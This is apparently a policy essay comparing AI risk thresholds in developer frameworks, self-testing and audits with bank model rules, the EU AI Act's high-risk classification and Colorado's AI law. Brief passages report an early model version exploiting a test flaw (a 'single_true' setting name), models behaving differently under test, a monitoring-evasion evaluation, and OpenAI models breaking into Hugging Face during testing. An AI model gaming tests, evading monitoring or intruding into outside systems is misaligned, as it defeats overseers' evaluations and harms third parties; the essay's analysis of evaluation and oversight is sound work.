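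Tests can also understate ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better instructions, further training or more time might bring out more ability. In the browser experiment, for example, a tester who gave up after 24 hours would have recorded a failure. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that evaluations may miss abilities in a model trained on a larger scale, and gives this as one reason to use compute as a first filter.

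Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known browser flaws, even at the lowest effort setting. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI suspected that past exposure to such flaws had inflated the score, so it built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

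A test that every new model passes is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired two tests it used for its High cyber threshold for this reason, and it may retire two of its biological tests. Saturation is less of a problem at the threshold the test was built for, because a perfect score still justifies that threshold's safeguards. But a perfect score on a test of novices' work doesn't show whether the model could assist an expert, so the developer needs a harder test for the higher threshold by the time the old one is saturated. Harder tests take longer to build and rely on scarcer experts.

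Some tests are faulty. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told that only one of the five candidates would. Some early versions of Astra inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true". OpenAI found the flaw by reading transcripts of the model's work. A reviewer who saw only the scores would probably have missed it.

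### When companies rewrite their thresholds

The thresholds keep changing. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company now treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable is odd for a safety rule, because it gives less attention to dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, which may deserve more.

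Two online commentaries criticised that version. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argued that OpenAI should track risks long before they become problems, and that society could not be expected to cope with manipulation at the old framework's Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old, but objected that OpenAI had not stated how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

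Anthropic has changed its policy more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, in 2023, included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It released four more versions by July, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new biological weapons and for automated AI research.

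The companies have serious replies. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also described the February rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It would be foolish to keep a bad test just for consistency, and both companies can fairly add that early thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet. OpenAI, for example, wrote most of its framework in 2023.

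These reasons support revising a threshold, but they are weak grounds for letting the company do so alone. Anthropic's argument about competitors supports a law that binds every company, which Anthropic itself says would be the best arrangement. Better knowledge can also justify a change, but when a company changes its threshold just as a model nears it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has learned something or wants to avoid the consequences.

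As a precaution, a company that changes a test or a threshold could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both results. OpenAI did this for the two biology tests that it retired with Astra, and the model failed both the old tests and the new ones. JPMorgan's reviewers skipped this comparison when the investment office replaced its value-at-risk model in 2012, so they had no reason to ask why the reported risk had halved.

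### The developer as its own examiner

A developer that tests its own model and decides which safeguards apply is in a similar position to a bank that uses its own model to calculate its capital requirement. Such banks understated their risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. A developer also saves money and time if its model stays below a threshold. It has more control over the result than a bank did, because it often writes the test, chooses the passing level and decides how long to keep testing.

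An AI developer may have less reason to hide a high score than a bank had to hide a high default estimate. The bank gained nothing from reporting one, whereas a Critical rating for hacking also advertises a very capable product. But the problem is worse in another way, because nobody can check a developer's estimates against later catastrophes as researchers checked the banks' estimates against later defaults.

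Outsiders find it hard to judge how independent a company's own testers are. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the previous month. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A bank examiner could settle whether a team still exists by asking for the bank's organisation chart.

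Toh and Jain describe three parties that could assign a model to a tier. Developers could do so quickly, but nobody would verify the result, while regulators would have authority but would be slow and crude. They prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies tiers from published tests and the developer's own declarations. Some outside testing already happens. OpenAI had Irregular test Astra's hacking ability and SecureBio, a non-profit, test its biological knowledge. But OpenAI published summaries of their findings in its own document, and neither group had a say in whether Astra would be released.

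Independent validation would first need proper access. SecureBio tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse, with the filters switched off, which is the right way to measure what a determined attacker might eventually get out of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but it could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. A bank validator who ran out of time could at least ask the bank to limit its use of the model until the validation was finished.

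Validators would also need to choose some of their own tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set measures and criteria themselves instead of confirming the ones a company has selected. JPMorgan's reviewers relied on test results that the investment office supplied. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers would be in a similar position because they comment on a risk report that the company wrote, though they would see it with few redactions and could ask questions.

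Anthropic's rules on who may review are fairly strict, but its rules on when a review must happen are weaker. A reviewer may have no financial interest in the company, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on working for such companies. Anthropic requires a review only if a model can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Crossing a biological threshold does not by itself trigger a review. The review may also come after the company has made its decision, since reviewers get 30 days and Anthropic has promised only to work towards having the review finished before its board sees the report.

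Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art soon adopt the second level, which gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. They also want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

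Even first-level audits would be more useful if a regulator collected the results. Bank supervisors learned little from one bank's estimate for one borrower but a good deal from comparing many estimates. AI scores can be compared in the same way. On what appears to be the same set of virology questions, SecureBio gave an early version of Astra 57.8%, excluding refusals, while OpenAI reported 55.8% or 63.1%, depending on how it treated refusals. All three scores are far above the 31% level, so the conclusion is the same regardless of tester or method. If a developer's scores for several models were consistently lower than an outside tester's, especially for models near a threshold, the regulator would have good reason to suspect bias.

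A regulator could also create a substitute for counting defaults. It could have outside testers keep retesting models that developers had placed below a threshold, as better methods appear, and record how often a model turns out to have been above it. If a developer cleared 20 models and later tests put 6 of them above the threshold, the regulator would have reason to trust the developer's next clearance much less. Developers would have to keep old models available for testing after withdrawing them from sale.

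## Definitions based on what the AI is used for

Tests of a model's abilities don't show how customers will use it. A model that reads documents well might summarise novels or help decide who gets a job interview. The EU's AI Act therefore has a separate set of rules based on an AI system's purpose, regardless of its training compute, test scores or developer's size. The Act classes a system as "high-risk" if its purpose is sensitive enough. The provider must then assess and reduce the system's risks, ensure it is accurate and allow for human oversight.

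Compliance costs enough that companies care whether a definition covers them. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* cites an estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product at a company with 50 employees.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route, in Article 6(1), covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

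The second route, in Article 6(2), is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. They fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Only the listed uses within each area count. Recruitment is listed, for example, but a system that answers new employees' questions about company policy normally is not. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can add a use if it poses at least as much risk as those already listed.

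Most of the detail on how to apply these rules comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification* (2026), but apparently had not done so by early December.

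Banks also consider purpose when they tier models, but they combine it with exposure. Annex III does not measure exposure, so a tool that ranks ten applicants a year is in the same class as one that ranks a million. The two approaches also protect different people. A model that sets small overdraft limits for individuals might be immaterial to a bank, but the Act classes it as high-risk because it evaluates people's creditworthiness. A model that assesses billions of euros of loans to companies could be among a bank's most material, yet the European Commission places it outside Annex III if it evaluates only companies.

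In the EU, a high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if the provider adds a human reviewer. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, by contrast, suggests that its examiners consider human oversight when they assess a bank's AI. The EU's approach stops providers from avoiding the rules by adding a token human approval step.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

Some systems with a listed use do little more than clerical work. Article 6(3) lets their providers exempt them, in five steps:

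1. The provider confirms that the system is high-risk only because of Annex III. The exemption does not apply to the product route.
2. The provider checks whether the system profiles people. If it does, it stays high-risk.
3. The provider checks whether the system meets at least one of four conditions. It must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews them, or prepare material for a later assessment.
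4. The provider looks at any larger system that the tool belongs to. If the combined system materially influences decisions about individuals, the tool loses its exemption.
5. The provider documents its assessment and registers the system in an EU database before putting it on the market.

Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A system can profile people other than those it makes decisions about. For example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions can qualify for the exemption if it uses anonymised data, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters.

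The European Commission treats the four conditions as a complete list, so a provider whose tool meets none of them cannot claim the exemption by arguing that the tool is harmless. If the tool meets one of the conditions, the provider does not have to show that every risk has been eliminated. This makes the exemption more predictable than a general test of "significant risk", though providers will still argue about what counts as "narrow" or "preparatory".

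### Two tools for handling CVs

Annex III covers a tool that compares each applicant's CV with a job description, scores it out of 100 and shows recruiters the top five, because the tool filters applications and evaluates candidates. The tool also profiles applicants by using personal data to judge their suitability, so the provider cannot use the exemption. Even without profiling, the exemption would not apply, because the score would influence who gets an interview, which is more than a procedural or preparatory task. These conclusions hold even if recruiters can overrule the ranking.

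A second tool copies every CV into the same layout and passes them all to the recruiters in the order they arrived. It processes personal data but does not evaluate the applicants, so it does not profile them. The Commission considers file format conversion a preparatory task, and the provider can exempt the tool once it has documented and registered its assessment.

The second tool would lose its exemption if an update added a "strong match" label. The same would probably happen if the vendor connected it to the first tool, because the Commission assesses split systems as a whole. Banks can sometimes reduce scrutiny by dividing one model into several, and the Commission's rule addresses that tactic. The rule also covers groups of AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

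The draft guidelines classify many other recruitment tools:

| Tool | Commission's draft answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches professional sites and shortlists candidates | High-risk | Affects who gets considered |
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | Affects who can succeed |
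| Confirms applicants' membership of a bar association | Exempt | Checks one fact |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Outside Annex III | The applicant controls it, not the employer |

The exemption depends on the task, regardless of how many people a mistake could affect. If the reformatting tool processes 10,000 CVs and drops a qualification from 2% of them, 200 applicants could miss interviews they deserved. The US bank agencies' exclusion of simple arithmetic has the same weakness.

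### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. Legislators thought the old definition of "safety component" was too unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A new paragraph excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of areas such as convenience, efficiency or quality control.

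A provider cannot avoid the rules just by calling its product a "performance optimiser", because the definition still includes components whose failure would endanger health and safety. Another new paragraph makes clear that this overrides the exclusion. For example, software that extends an insulin pump's battery life has no declared safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault in it could cause a wrong dose. It would not be one if a fault could do nothing worse than dim the screen. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way, so the change is narrower than the part about declared purpose suggests.

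The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by August 2028.

The duties for Annex III systems will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for the product route on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Legislators blamed the postponement on delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission had wanted to tie the start dates to when standards became available, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, according to Paul, Weiss.

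Systems already on the market when the duties start need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model. A vendor could sell one copy of its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Most software changes too often for the exemption to last long, but the rule gives vendors a reason to delay major improvements, including ones that would make a tool safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

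### The register of exempted systems

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems they had exempted under Article 6(3). The EU's data protection bodies objected, and Parliament and the Council kept the requirement. In the final regulation they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to enter a summary of why the system qualifies or list the countries where it is available. They must still name the condition they rely on, keep the full assessment, and give it to national authorities on request.

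The result is similar to the registers in which some banks list tools they have judged not to be models. The EU database is better in one respect, because people outside the company can consult it, and the Commission encourages customers to check it before they buy. But an outsider who finds the CV-reformatting tool there will see that its provider considers it preparatory, not why. The entry also doesn't have to state what change would reopen the decision, which was the most useful column in the bank register described earlier.

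The database also leaves out systems that their providers decide fall outside Annex III. The provider of the reformatting tool could market it as a general document converter and argue that it needed no exemption and therefore no registration. A provider that wants to avoid attention has some reason to take that view. Authorities can re-examine a classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules, but they have to find the system first.

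### Whether companies can classify their own systems

The earliest evidence is now mainly of historical interest. In March 2023, before the Act was final, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) reviewed 106 systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been between 18% and 58%. The review did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which would probably have settled some of the unclear cases. Another early study, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), found that the computer scientists on its team recognised some high-risk cases that the lawyer missed, and vice versa.

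In 2026 the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 628 German AI start-ups from public descriptions of their products, using a language model and then human legal review. Of the 559 it could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The institute concluded that this was well above the 5–15% the Commission had predicted in 2021.

That comparison is misleading because the Commission's figure was a share of AI applications, while the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest use. The start-ups had about four uses each. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). Uses within one company are probably similar, which would put the true share of high-risk uses above 7%, but the result alone does not show that the Commission was wrong. The smaller proportion of unclear cases is encouraging,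 though the two reviews covered different kinds of company.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff test a web questionnaire for classifying AI systems. They watched 11 people use it and let the other 67 work alone. In the first group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying a system with the tool. In the second, 21 people reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about whether other EU laws required an outside assessment of their product. People also struggled with the term "safety component", and with systems that were unfinished or had many functions.

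Several participants misclassified systems because they considered how somebody might misuse them, although the Act classifies systems by intended use. Considering misuse is still a sensible way to think about danger. Each participant classified their own system, so the study could not measure how often two people would disagree about the same one. Schnitzer and colleagues collected their data before the Commission's draft guidelines and the July amendments, both of which may have made the task easier.

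### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It regulated "high-risk" systems and required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators replaced it in May, before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

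Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, drops the "high-risk" label. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas those decisions fall in, including jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education. These areas overlap heavily with those in Annex III of the EU AI Act.

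Colorado's amended AI law imposes much lighter duties. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that legislators removed the duty to prevent discrimination. Companies must still tell people about the technology, and people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and sometimes have a person reconsider the decision. But many of the industries most likely to use such tools are exempt, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it.

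Colorado's definition depends on what a tool does in an actual decision, whereas the EU's relies mainly on the purpose the provider intended. Colorado's approach makes it harder for a provider to avoid the law by describing its product carefully, but a developer may not know whether the law covers its tool until a customer starts using it.

Neither Colorado's rules nor the EU's high-risk duties have yet applied to any company, so there is no record of how companies avoid them, unlike for bank capital rules and asset thresholds.

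### How well the approach suits frontier AI

A rule based on use works best when the harm comes from an identifiable decision. To check whether a CV-ranking tool treats older applicants unfairly, for example, an investigator can compare its scores for similar people of different ages. Such a rule also doesn't go out of date as training gets cheaper, because it covers any tool that ranks applicants, whether the tool took 10^20 operations to train or 10^27.

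A definition based on use is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. The European Commission would treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Banning those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote them. The provider can either accept the high-risk duties for a product that people mostly use for harmless tasks, or exclude high-risk uses everywhere it describes the product.

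If an AI assistant's provider excludes recruitment from its intended uses, a manager can still paste 50 CVs into the assistant and ask for the best five. The applicants face the same risk as they would from the specialised ranking tool, but the provider has kept the assistant out of the high-risk class. An employer that gives the assistant this new purpose may take on the provider's duties.

Deliberate misuse is a bigger gap in the high-risk category. The Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, and no provider will declare that its model is intended for making biological weapons. Annex III doesn't list help with weapons or hacking. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold for biological risk without being a high-risk system under the Act. The Act addresses these dangers mainly through its rules on systemic-risk models.

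The July amendments include one rule that does cover misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if generating such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could write similar rules for other kinds of misuse, but somebody would have to test what each model can do, so the rules would partly be capability triggers. The rules would also need to come earlier, because European and British regulators were already investigating sexualised images made with tools such as X's Grok by the time this ban was agreed.

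The high-risk duties also come too late to prevent harm during training or testing, because a provider only has to meet them by the time it puts a system on the market or into service. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. A developer might also use an unreleased model to design its successor, a risky use that is not on the list.

Supporters of use-based rules can reply that most of the harm observed so far has come from people using AI, not from training it. Biased hiring tools and fake sexual images hurt people now, while nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with a frontier model. This is a strong argument for having rules on use and not replacing them with rules based only on a model's size. It is a weaker argument for relying on use-based rules alone. We can infer little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from a few years without one, and harm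 that appears in use is often easier to prevent earlier, when the developer can make one fix for all customers.
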